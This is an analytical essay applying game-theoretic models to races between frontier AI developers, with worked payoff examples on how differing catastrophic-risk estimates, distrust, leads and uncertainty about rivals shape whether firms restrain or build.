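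*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reaches a similar result with a different model. In it, two countries are certain to build artificial general intelligence and choose only whether to accelerate. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that a country at normal speed has a 20 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain worth 2.4 (0.3 times the difference of 8). Acceleration by either country also harms both. If that harm is below 2.4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 2.4, mutual caution is stable.

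Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the danger. If one country estimated the shared cost at 4 and the other at 1, the first would need only reassurance to hold back, while the second would accelerate regardless of what the first did. The same thing can happen between two firms.

### A worried firm and a sceptical one

Let W and L both be 1 and D be 9, so the threshold is 10 per cent. Firm A's leader puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent and firm B's leader at 2 per cent. If A builds alone, its leader expects a payoff of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.50.

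| Outcome | Payoff to A, which puts the risk at 25% | Payoff to B, which puts the risk at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival restrains | −1.50 | 0.80 |
| It restrains, its rival builds | −3.00 | −1.16 |
| Both build | −2.25 | −0.18 |

A is in an assurance game. If B restrains, A prefers to restrain too, even though building would win it the whole market. B is in a prisoner's dilemma and does better by building whatever A does. A can predict that B will build, so it builds too, because that means losing 2.25 rather than 3.00. One sceptical firm is enough to prevent mutual restraint, even though its rival would have restrained if it had.

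Mutual restraint depends on the lower of the two estimates, so a survey that reported only their average, 13.5 per cent, would give the wrong impression. If both leaders held that average view, they would be in an assurance game and could hold back together. Raising A's estimate from 25 to 50 per cent would raise the average but not change the outcome. Similarly, a campaign to warn the industry about AI could persuade mainly people who were already worried, which would raise the average a good deal without changing the race.

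Han and colleagues expected a team that considers the risk unlikely to leave out safety measures more often. In this game the damage is wider, because the team that believes in the risk also ends up building.

Each firm, by its own estimate, would still do better under an enforceable pact than if both built, A by 2.25 and B by 0.18. A would comply without any threat of punishment, as long as it could see that B was complying too. B would do better to cheat unless it faced a penalty of more than 0.80, four fifths of the value of winning. B also has much less reason to sign, and would prefer the race if its losses from inspections or leaked trade secrets exceeded 0.18.

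The effect of a small change in B's estimate depends on whether anyone can enforce the pact. Suppose safety tests persuade B's leader to raise her estimate from 2 to 6 per cent. Without enforcement she still builds, because 6 per cent is below the 10 per cent threshold. With enforcement, the pact is now worth 0.54 to her, three times as much as before, and a penalty of just over 0.40 is enough to make her comply. Evidence that doesn't convince a sceptic can therefore still make an enforceable treaty easier to reach.

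B is an invented company, and no head of a frontier developer has publicly put the risk at 2 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that most people with the power to decide are worried enough for an agreement to be possible, because Amodei and Musk have given figures of 10 per cent or more and Altman and Hassabis have acknowledged the danger. But Altman's "not zero" and Hassabis's "probably non-negligible" could describe 2 per cent as well as 25. Since the lowest estimate decides the outcome, the leaders who have given no number matter more here than Amodei and Musk.

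### When the sceptic no longer wants a pact

So far we have assumed that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good. Losing may be much less bad, since the loser could still sell its existing products and benefit from new medicines that the winner's AI discovers. If L is 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold probability stays at 10 per cent and A is still in an assurance game.

If both firms build, B now expects a payoff of 0.98 × 0.25 − 0.02 × 9, or 0.065. That is more than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint, so B is in deadlock and would refuse to sign even a pact that nobody could break.

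A firm is in deadlock when its payoff from mutual building is above 0. This happens when (1 − p)(W − L)/2 > pD, or when p is below (W − L)/(W − L + 2D). With L at 0.5, that limit is 0.5 divided by 18.5, or 2.7 per cent. If losing does no harm, the limit rises to 5.3 per cent, and if losing is at least as bad as winning is good, no firm is ever in deadlock. B's leader would want a pact again if she raised her estimate by only about one percentage point, but she would have to raise it by more than eight points to keep to one without enforcement.

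A gentler rivalry makes a pact harder to reach, even though it reduces the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams that mind less about losing take more precautions. Those teams choose how carefully to build, but they cannot agree not to build at all. A firm that is fairly comfortable with coming second may well build more carefully and still see no reason to stop.

Deadlock also depends on what the firms give up when they restrain. A payoff of 0 means that neither ever gets the technology, which fits a permanent ban but not a pause. Suppose instead that the firms pause and then race on equal terms. B's leader expects the pause to cut the risk from 2 to 1 per cent, and she values the later race a tenth less because it comes later. Mutual restraint is then worth about 0.14 to B (0.9 times 0.1575), compared with 0.065 from racing now. B is no longer in deadlock and would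 welcome an enforceable pause, though it would still be tempted to cheat.

A sceptic who thinks the pause would not reduce the risk at all will see only the delay and refuse. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, where somebody builds the system anyway, deadlock cannot arise, because mutual acceleration gives both countries the same chances as mutual caution but has an added downside. A sceptic who would reject a ban may therefore accept a pause, provided she thinks it will make the technology at least a little safer.

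### When each firm thinks itself safer

Two firms can also disagree about whose system would be dangerous. In the earlier example, both leaders reported an overall risk of 17.5 per cent, but each put it at 5 per cent if their own firm won and 30 per cent if the other did. The table compares them with two leaders who agree that the risk is 17.5 per cent whoever wins. W and L are again 1, and D is 9.

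| Outcome | 17.5% whoever wins | 5% if it wins, 30% if its rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival restrains | −0.75 | 0.50 |
| It restrains, its rival builds | −2.40 | −3.40 |
| Both build | −1.58 | −1.45 |

Leaders who agree about the risk are in an assurance game, while leaders who each trust their own firm more are in a prisoner's dilemma. This is because a firm that builds alone faces only the risk from its own system, which each distrustful leader puts at 5 per cent. Distrust also gives a firm a stronger reason to join the race if its rival builds. Joining is then worth 1.95 to a distrustful firm and about 0.83 to a firm that thinks both are equally risky.

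Leaders do not need to be very conceited for this to happen. If a leader's overall estimate is 17.5 per cent, she is tempted to build as soon as she puts the risk from her own firm below 10 per cent and the risk from her rival above 25. A published p(doom) would not show this difference, because a leader who tells an interviewer that the risk is 25 per cent could be thinking of 8 per cent for her own company and 42 for the others.

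The founders of three frontier developers have given reasons for starting them that hint at such beliefs. Musk wanted OpenAI to be a counterpoint to Google, which suggests, in the terms of the game, that he thought the risk was high if Google won. Amodei has said that Anthropic's future founders felt such an important technology had to be built well, which has more to do with the risk from one's own firm.

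The case of xAI is less clear. Musk said that others would build the technology with or without him. A developer can give that reason without thinking himself any safer than his rivals, because building is the best response to a rival that builds. But Musk also claimed that he could make robots safe if his own company built them, which is a belief about his own firm. By then he was competing with OpenAI, which he had helped found as a safeguard against Google.

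Founders have good reasons to describe their motives favorably, and none of these accounts includes a number. Grace reports a more general version of the worry behind these accounts, which is that slowing down could give less responsible developers an advantage.

In this example, the firms would still race even if each showed the other that its safety work is good. Suppose each leader learns that the rival's system is as safe as her own, so both now put the risk at 5 per cent whoever wins. Building alone is still worth 0.50, so both firms still build. Each now loses 0.45 when both build, instead of 1.45, which makes a pact less valuable than before. Suppose instead that each leader learns that her own system is as dangerous as her rival's, at 30 per cent. Building alone is then worth −2.00, and both firms would prefer mutual restraint. Evidence that a firm's own systems are dangerous can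 therefore encourage restraint more than reassurance about its rival's systems can.

The opposite belief, that the rival is safer, can lead a firm to step aside. Suppose a leader puts the risk at 30 per cent if her own firm wins and at 5 per cent if the rival does. If the rival builds, her firm expects −1.70 from joining the race and −1.40 from staying out, so it stays out. With these payoffs and the rival's risk at 5 per cent, she must put her own firm's risk above 24 per cent for it to stay out. OpenAI promises something like this in its charter, which says it will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to success first. A firm is unlikely to conclude that a rival is safer if its founders started it because they distrusted everyone else.

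### If the loser's system is dangerous too

The result that a worried firm always follows a sceptical one assumes a single winner, whose system alone determines whether there is a catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* defends this assumption by supposing that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or stop anyone from building it. If the first system lacks that power, a second firm that builds its own adds a second source of danger.

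Firm A again has W and L at 1 and D at 9. If B builds and A stays out, A's expected payoff is −3.00. If A also builds, its chances of winning and losing cancel out, and its expected payoff is −9 times the probability of catastrophe with both firms building. A should therefore stay out if its entry would raise that probability from 25 per cent to more than 33.3 per cent. If each firm's system has an independent 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does so is 44 per cent. A's expected payoff from building would be −3.94, so it stays out even though B builds. B puts the risk from each system at 2 per cent and builds whether or not A does.

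If a loser's AI can also cause doom, pausing may be the only stable outcome at high levels of risk, according to the post's reply to a reader. The same calculation applies if the race makes the winner careless, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In either case, a worried firm would have a reason to stop alone, which it never has in the basic game.

But a company's belief that its own system is safe can remove that reason. If A's leader thinks her system has only a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and B's has a 25 per cent chance, she will put the combined risk at 29 per cent. That is below 33.3 per cent, so A joins the race. A company can be sincerely alarmed about its rival's system and still conclude that adding its own would do little harm.

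### If one firm is ahead

Real companies rarely have even odds of winning. Suppose instead that B thinks it would win 70 per cent of the time if both firms built. With L back at 1, B expects 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.18, or about 0.21, from mutual building. It is therefore in deadlock even though losing is as bad as winning is good, and would be at any risk estimate below 4.3 per cent. The threshold probability stays at 10 per cent, because a firm that builds alone wins whether or not it started ahead.

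The firms can also disagree about who is ahead. If both put the risk at 2 per cent and both think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, both will refuse a pact, although at least one must be overestimating its chances. Overconfidence about winning has less effect on a firm that thinks the risk is high. At A's estimate of 25 per cent, mutual restraint would be better for A than mutual building even if A were certain to win.

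A lead can also make a firm more willing to restrain itself. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses makes its system safe but slows down. Unlike a firm that restrains itself in the two-firm game, it can still win if its lead is large enough.

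Their formulas can be applied to a case in which the winner takes everything, a loss of control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the leading state would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent, and its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21 despite the danger. It has little to lose, so it races. The leader knows this but still pauses, because its lead is large enough that pausing gives it an expected payoff of 0.51, compared with 0.45 if it also raced.

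Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. The two states agree on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, but they act as if one were worried and the other sceptical. So when one company slows down while another speeds up, they do not necessarily disagree about the danger, as the second may just be behind. The Roussel paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, does not cover states that disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, which it leaves to future work. It therefore does not show what happens when a laggard is also a sceptic. In the example, a laggard that thought a catastrophe would be less bad would be even keener to race.

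### If the firms count the damage differently

A and B have also had the same D in every example, as if both leaders cared equally about a catastrophe. If they don't, the effect is the same as if they disagreed about its probability, because p and D affect a firm's choice only through the product of D and the odds of a catastrophe, p/(1 − p). Dividing each payoff by 1 − p shows this. It changes the units but not the firm's preferences, and the payoff from building alone becomes W minus D times p/(1 − p). D is multiplied by the same odds in the two other outcomes where somebody builds.

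For A, the odds are 1 to 3 and D is 9, so the product is 3. For B, the odds are 1 to 49 and D is the same, so the product is about 0.18. If B's leader came to agree with A that the risk is 25 per cent, but thought D was only 0.55 for her firm, the product would again be about 0.18, and B would act exactly as it did when she thought the risk was 2 per cent. A leader who still puts the risk at 2 per cent will be in an assurance game if she thinks a catastrophe is more than 49 times as bad as winning is good.

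A firm could have such a low D because it counts only its own losses. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of the safety research, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The firms ignore any other harm the disaster might do. Fudenberg and Koh note that mutual restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of society's losses.

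In the two-firm game, a company that cares only about profit might count the end of its business as a loss about equal to the prize for winning. Its D would then be 1 and its threshold 50 per cent, so it would build even at A's estimate of 25 per cent. Ash's claim that the risk must be well above 50 per cent is roughly right for such a company. A law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause would raise such a company's D, but only for disasters after which courts still function and the company can afford the damages.

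## What changes with more firms, or when rivals' beliefs are unknown?

Unlike in the two-firm game, at least five companies train frontier AI systems, and each has to guess what most of the others believe, because few of their leaders have stated a probability of catastrophe. With more firms, it is more likely that at least one is sceptical of the risk. Uncertainty about rivals' beliefs can harm cooperation just as much, because firms that are all worried enough to hold back may still build if they doubt that the others are worried.

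### Everyone matches the least cautious firm

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Mattias Polborn (2025) studies rivals who choose how far to develop a technology rather than whether to build it at all. His opening example is the wartime race for the atomic bomb, when physicists disagreed about whether an explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe was convinced it could not, while Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first test that the chance was about ten per cent.

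In the model, each firm chooses how loosely to restrict its AI, for instance how much the system may do on its own. There is a critical level of looseness, but nobody knows where it is. If any firm reaches it, everyone suffers a catastrophe, which is valued at −1. Otherwise the firms compete for a prize, and looser restrictions give a firm a better chance of winning it. If the prize is worth 0.1, a firm will accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk to raise its chance of winning by ten points.

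A firm that is stricter than its least strict rival can relax to that rival's level and become more likely to win. This adds no danger, because the rival is already that lax. So in any stable outcome where no firm randomises its choice, all firms choose the same level of strictness, even if they value winning very differently.

Complete recklessness by every firm is always stable, because a firm that holds back alone lowers its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. A more cautious level can also be stable if no firm wants to take more risk. The firm that values winning most is the first to be tempted, so the amount of caution possible depends only on that firm's preferences, and making the other firms value winning less has no effect.

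The outcome also depends on how decisive a lead is, which Polborn measures with a parameter, α. If one of two firms is 10 per cent looser than the other, it wins 57 per cent of the time when α is 3 and 95 per cent of the time when α is 30. Suppose the prize is 0.1, meaning that both firms consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, and that risk rises in proportion to looseness. The safest stable outcome for two firms then carries a 6.7 per cent risk of catastrophe when α is 3 and 42 per cent when α is 30. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, which models uncertainty about rivals' capabilities, also finds that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most assumptions.

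Polborn finds, surprisingly, that two rivals are worse than many if no firm would accept a 50-50 gamble between the prize and a catastrophe. With many rivals, a slightly looser safety setting is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the firm that causes it, regardless of how many others it harms.

Polborn's formula gives a risk of 32 per cent with five firms when α is 30, compared with 42 per cent with two. This overstates the improvement, because the formula ensures only that no firm would gain from a small change in its restrictions. At 32 per cent, one of the five could loosen its restrictions by a further 5 per cent and raise its chance of winning from 20 to 52 per cent. The risk would rise by only 1.6 percentage points, so the firm would do it. Under a stricter condition that Polborn also states, which rules out such large gains, the risk with five firms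 is about 38 per cent, so in this example the risk is still higher with two firms, but not by much.

The result also depends on all firms sharing a single critical level, so that a second system at that level adds no danger. If each system had its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe, more firms would mean more chances of one.

### From different values to different beliefs

In Polborn's model, firms agree about the danger and differ only in how much they want to win. Applying the model to firms that disagree about the danger is an inference, not one of his results, but the main argument carries over. A firm that is stricter than its rival can still relax to the rival's level without adding danger, however large it believes the danger is, so all firms end up equally strict. If they value winning equally, the firm with the lowest estimate of the risk will be the first to want to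 become less strict.

Suppose two leaders value the prize at 0.1, α is 3, and one thinks any given level of looseness is five times as risky as the other does. The sceptic stops loosening at the level where she puts the chance of catastrophe at 6.7 per cent. Her worried rival puts the chance at 33 per cent but matches that level anyway. In the game where firms either restrain or build, a sceptic also drew a worried firm into the race, but here she determines how far both go as well.

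Disagreement weakens the case for having many rivals. Each new firm slightly reduces the temptation to be reckless, but its leader may see less danger than anyone else. When α is 30, the benefit of having five firms instead of two disappears if the least worried of the five thinks any given level is about 9 per cent less risky than the original two did.

### The unilateralist's curse

The chance that at least one firm underestimates the danger rises with the number of firms. Suppose building would be a mistake, and each of five firms has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging the risk so low that it builds anyway. The chance that none of them builds is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent.

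Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this as a general problem that arises whenever any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all the members want the common good and their estimates are right on average, the member with the most optimistic estimate of its value will act, and that estimate is probably too high. In one of their examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates. One person deciding alone would take the harmful step about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody takes it is about 50 per cent.

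One of their historical cases is the release of wild rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released them, and a wealthy grazier called Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same arithmetic applies to a pact that needs every firm's signature. If each of five firms has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good pact, the pact has a 41 per cent chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the reverse of the original problem.

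The 41 per cent figure is probably too high for companies that hire from one another and read the same research, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of any firm being wrong would be only 10 per cent, but when they were wrong, no firm would disagree and warn the others.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They suggest that the group share its data and arguments, although people often still disagree after a full briefing. They also suggest that each member ask what she should believe if her own estimate turns out to be the most optimistic. In their example, each member of a group of two should act only if her estimate of the benefit is more than about half the size of a typical error, and each member of a group of four only if it is larger than a typical error.

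Members can also keep their own opinions but act on the group's decision, a rule summed up in the paper as "comply in action, defy in thought". If five firms each erred 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. Scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next year.

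However, a vote among frontier developers would be biased. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought an initiative harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means will lean in its favour. People who never founded an AI company because they considered advanced AI too dangerous to build would have no vote.

### What if the lone optimist is right?

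Some people who ignored everyone else's objections turned out to be right. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) called it embarrassing that their principle could be read as telling Galileo to obey the Church. They suggested that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good, or that humanity was lucky in its bets on science. Only the first explanation gives much reason to welcome acting alone in the future, and only where people are still too deferential.

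In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks institutions often contain the problem. A chemist can put forward a promising molecule that may have side effects, because many later tests exist to catch them. Markets even benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

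History is also a poor guide to the worst mistakes, because nobody would be left to record one that ended humanity. The lone optimist has the best case for going ahead when others can stop or reverse the step if it goes wrong. Rivals may learn something from a company that releases a limited product against their advice, but they will have no chance to apply the lesson if it builds a system that nobody can control.

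### How sure must a firm be of its rival?

So far each firm has known what its rival would do. Roussel and colleagues note that the outcome of an assurance game depends on trust and on how well the firms signal their intentions. The earlier payoffs, with W and L at 1 and D at 9, show how much trust a firm needs.

If a firm puts the risk at 25 per cent, it does 1.50 better by restraining than by building when its rival restrains, and 0.75 worse when its rival builds. It should therefore restrain if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will. A firm that puts the risk at 12 per cent gains only 0.20 by restraining when its rival restrains and loses 0.88 when its rival builds, so it needs to be about 81 per cent sure that its rival will restrain. For any risk estimate p above 10 per cent, the required confidence is (1 − p)/9p.

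| The firm's own risk estimate | Chance of its rival's restraint that it needs |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | No chance is high enough |
| 11% | 90% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 18.2% | 50% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 11% |

Two firms can both be in an assurance game and still need very different amounts of trust. Fear of losing affects how much trust a firm needs, although it had no effect on the threshold probability. A firm that holds back while its rival builds is worse off by (1 − p)(W + L)/2. If L were 3 instead of 1, this loss would rise from 0.75 to 1.50 for the firm at 25 per cent. The loss would then equal the 1.50 that the firm gains by matching its rival's restraint, so the firm would need a one-in-two chance that its rival will hold back, instead of one in three.

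The more rivals a firm has, the less confident it can be that all of them will hold back. If it has four rivals and each is independently 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only 66 per cent. A firm that puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent would still hold back, but one that puts it at 12 per cent would build. The second firm would hold back only if each rival were about 95 per cent likely to do so.

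### When worried firms doubt each other

That calculation treats the rivals' decisions as unrelated, but each rival is trying to guess what the others will do, and all of them see much the same evidence. Economists study such situations with global games, which Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) define in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* as games in which the players are unsure of the payoffs and each observes them with some error.

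Their reasoning applies to the two AI firms. Suppose both measure the same danger, and each measurement may be off by about a percentage point. A firm that measures less than 10 per cent will build regardless of what its rival does. A firm that measures 10.1 per cent would hold back if it were almost certain that its rival would too. But there is nearly an even chance that the rival measured less than 10 per cent and will build, so this firm builds as well.

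A firm that puts the danger at 10.2 per cent can work this out, so it also builds, and so does a firm at 10.3 per cent. The same reasoning applies at each higher estimate until a firm needs no more than even odds that its rival will hold back, because half the time the rival will have measured a higher danger than it did. With these payoffs, doubt about the rival therefore raises the estimate at which restraint becomes possible from 10 to 18.2 per cent.

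Two firms that both measure 15 per cent will therefore build, even if each is sure that the other's measurement is well above 10 per cent. Each has to worry that the other may underestimate its concern, or may expect its own concern to be underestimated. This happens even when the measurement errors are small. Morris and Shin (2000) write in *Global Games* that a "grain of doubt" about an opponent's behaviour can have large consequences.

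If the firms' estimates differ, the theory has a simple test for two players with two choices. For each stable outcome, the test takes what each firm would lose if it alone abandoned that outcome, and multiplies the two losses. As the errors become very small, the players end up at the outcome with the larger product. With firms at 25 and 12 per cent, the product is 0.30 for mutual restraint (1.50 times 0.20) and 0.66 for mutual building (0.75 times 0.88), so they build, although both would rather restrain together. If the second firm's estimate were above 14.3 per cent, the test would favour restraint.

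The result is more pessimistic with more than two players. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) models a group of hunters who can either hunt a stag together or catch hares alone. A hunter whose signal leaves them exactly undecided should consider every number of cooperating companions equally likely. For an undecided firm with four rivals, this means only a one-in-five chance that all four hold back, compared with 66 per cent in the earlier calculation. If all the firms that build have an equal chance of winning, the risk estimate needed for restraint rises from about 18 per cent with two firms to roughly 28 per cent with five.

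A high estimate of catastrophic risk does not guarantee restraint either. The theory predicts restraint only if, at some level of danger, a firm would hold back even if its rival built. The basic two-firm game has no such level, so two very worried firms could remain stuck in a race.

The theory also assumes that everyone is measuring the same thing and knows how the errors arise. It does not cover leaders who look at the same evidence with different priors. A leader who thinks that other companies habitually underestimate the danger will put the chance that a rival holds back below 50 per cent. If she puts it at 30 per cent, she will hold back only if her own estimate of the danger is above 27 per cent. Her rival will see only her decision to build, even if it rests on mistaken distrust.

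People probably don't follow such long chains of reasoning, but Morris and Shin argue that they don't have to, because a player who simply assumes the others could do anything will often reach the same decision. Van Damme and Carlsson cite experiments in which people frequently failed to reach the outcome that was best for all of them.

### Would it help to say so in public?

If doubt about others' beliefs causes part of the problem, leaders might help by stating their beliefs openly. In *Multiple equilibria?*, a guide to global games from Germany's central bank, Anand and König (2026) tell policymakers that financial fragility depends on the structure of information and beliefs as well as on economic fundamentals. AI companies that distrust one another face a similar problem.

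A public statement can achieve more than the same words in private. When a leader warns four rivals separately, each learns what she thinks but not whether the others have heard it. If she warns them together in public, each also knows that the others know. Morris and Shin call this extra effect of public information the publicity multiplier. They cite a study of Super Bowl advertising in which sellers of products that are more attractive when other people buy them too, such as computers and beer, paid a premium for the large shared audience, while battery makers did not.

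Public information can also weaken restraint. Morris and Shin show that bad public news can make everyone more cautious about relying on others, even if each player's private information is so good that the news barely changes her own estimate. In the AI game, a leader who publicly dismisses the danger might lead her rivals to build even if she convinces none of them, because each may suspect that she has convinced the others.

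Even an honest warning could backfire, by making rivals trust a leader less than if she had said nothing. Rivals who know her payoffs can work out from her estimate of catastrophic risk how confident she must be of their restraint before she will hold back herself. If she announces 25 per cent, she needs only a one-in-three chance that they will hold back. If she announces 12 per cent, she still sounds worried, but she needs 81 per cent confidence, so they may well build.

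The more obvious difficulty is that leaders' statements about their beliefs and plans are cheap talk, the game theorists' term for messages that neither reduce the sender's payoff nor bind her. A sceptic who puts the risk at 2 per cent and plans to build expects a payoff of 0.80 if her rival restrains and −0.18 if it builds too. She therefore gains 0.98 if she can get the rival to restrain by persuading it that she is alarmed and will hold back. An alarmed leader would say the same thing, so such statements do little to help the rival tell the two apart.

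Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the problem with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. Accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 per cent sure the other person will accept. They think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person beforehand.

The more worried a firm is about catastrophe, the less it should discount such talk. Suppose a rival promises restraint and, if honest, will certainly keep its word. A firm that puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent can take the promise seriously even if it thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the rival is lying. A firm that puts the risk at 12 per cent can do so only if it thinks the chance of a lie is no more than about one in five.

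A firm can also show its intentions by acting first. Polborn notes that players who move in turn can avoid the worse stable outcomes and reach the best one. In the two-firm game, suppose the firm whose estimate is 25 per cent visibly holds back before its rival decides. The rival then knows what the first firm has done, and will follow if its own estimate is above 10 per cent. The first firm now needs only a one-in-four chance that the rival is that worried. If the first firm's estimate is 12 per cent, the confidence it needs falls from 81 to 45 per cent. These figures assume that the first firm cannot rejoin the race if its rival builds. If it could, going first would be less risky, but the rival would have less reason to believe that the restraint would last.

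## Would firms race even if they agreed about the risk?

Several recent economic models assume that all frontier developers accept the same estimate of catastrophic risk, and that each knows the others accept it. Nobody would then build merely out of doubt about what a rival believed, but in some of these models the developers race anyway. If those models are right, persuading sceptics would do little to slow the race, and anyone who wants to slow it should try to change what firms gain by winning.

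### A disaster that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) has the most pessimistic result. In its model, two players (states or firms) are close to finishing artificial general intelligence. Each can deploy its system or let the other go first. Deploying costs I. A deployed system is safe with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the player that deployed it gains V and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose D.

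Let V be 20, I be 8, π be 0.8 and D be 100. A player that deploys first expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8, or −12. A player that lets its rival deploy expects −20. Both are losses, but going first is better by 8, so each player tries to go first. If the disaster were ten times worse, deploying first would be worth −192 and letting the rival deploy would be worth −200, so the advantage of going first would still be 8.

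Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether or not the player goes first, as in the earlier two-firm game when a rival builds, so it cancels out and leaves πV − I. Going first is better whenever V is above I/π, which is 10 here. To break even after allowing for the disaster, the player would need a V of 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. If D rises to 1,000, the upper end rises to 260 and the lower end stays at 10.

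Tan thinks nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first survives as long as its enemy doesn't either. Its payoff from waiting is then about 0 instead of −20, and the fear of destruction keeps it from attacking.

The players' beliefs still have some influence, because π remains in the calculation. If both thought the system had only a 30 per cent chance of being safe, V would have to exceed 26.7, so neither would deploy with V at 20. But they would hold back only because an unsafe system earns nothing, and would do so even if a disaster did them no harm.

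Tan argues that a limited disaster, the "Chernobyl moment" that some people expect to make AI developers cooperate, would not stop the race by itself. The incidents of 2026 partly tested this prediction. After such a disaster, players would raise their estimates of D, but D cancels out. However, they could also learn that their systems are less safe than they thought. In the example, a disaster that lowered π from 0.8 to 0.3 would stop both players from deploying.

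A warning could even speed up the race if each player trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. Letting the rival deploy then adds an expected loss of 10, a tenth of D, the loss from a disaster. The player would do better to deploy first even if the technology were worth nothing. If a warning led the player to double its estimate of D, the added loss would double too, so under these beliefs the players who expect the worst disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

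Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy, but not with a future in which neither does. He defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so a player should expect its rival to continue. But a player that was sure its rival would never deploy could get 0 by holding back too, instead of −12 by deploying. Throughout the suicide region, a player expects to lose by deploying, so the two are in an assurance game, in which mutual restraint is stable if each player trusts the other to hold back.

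In that game, a player would be tempted to break a pact if the size of the disaster, D, were 30, but not if it were 100. At 30, the player would expect to gain 2 by deploying while its rival waited. Tan's result therefore applies to players who already expect their rivals to deploy. Fear of a disaster will not stop those players from deploying, but it could still help players who have a chance to agree beforehand.

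### When firms can slow down and speed up again

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses its speed at every moment, from a full stop to full speed, and can see how far its rival has progressed. A firm at full speed moves faster than safety research, and the danger begins only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research.

The outcome depends on the hazard, which is the likelihood of disaster per unit of time while capabilities are ahead of safety. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard is the same however far ahead capabilities are. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 20 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 10 per cent, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give the results in this table, where "pacing" means keeping level with safety research.

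| Hazard per year | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

The 5 per cent limit is the extra annual profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. Their profits grow by a net 10 per cent a year when both race, and by 5 per cent when both keep pace with safety research. If the hazard is below 5 per cent, the extra growth is worth more to them than the extra safety. Both firms would then rather race together than pace together, so they are in deadlock and neither would want a pact.

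Between 5 and 10 per cent, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, it does better to race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leading firm slows down, lets its rival catch up and then has to race anyway. It earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss is enough to keep a firm that distrusts its rival from slowing down.

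When the hazard is above 10 per cent, a firm that is ahead slows down even if its rival will not. By keeping level with safety research, it gives up half of the 20 per cent growth that its own progress would bring, but avoids a larger hazard. It can avoid the hazard alone because only the more advanced firm creates it. In Tan's model, by contrast, a player that holds back achieves nothing because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system.

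These firms can accept a level of risk that is terrible for everyone else. They race when the chance of a disaster is 4 per cent a year, which amounts to 33 per cent if it continues for ten years. Pacing also becomes unattractive if safety research has fallen too far behind. The leading firm would give up a great deal of growth while waiting for the research to catch up, and its existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime, so it races on.

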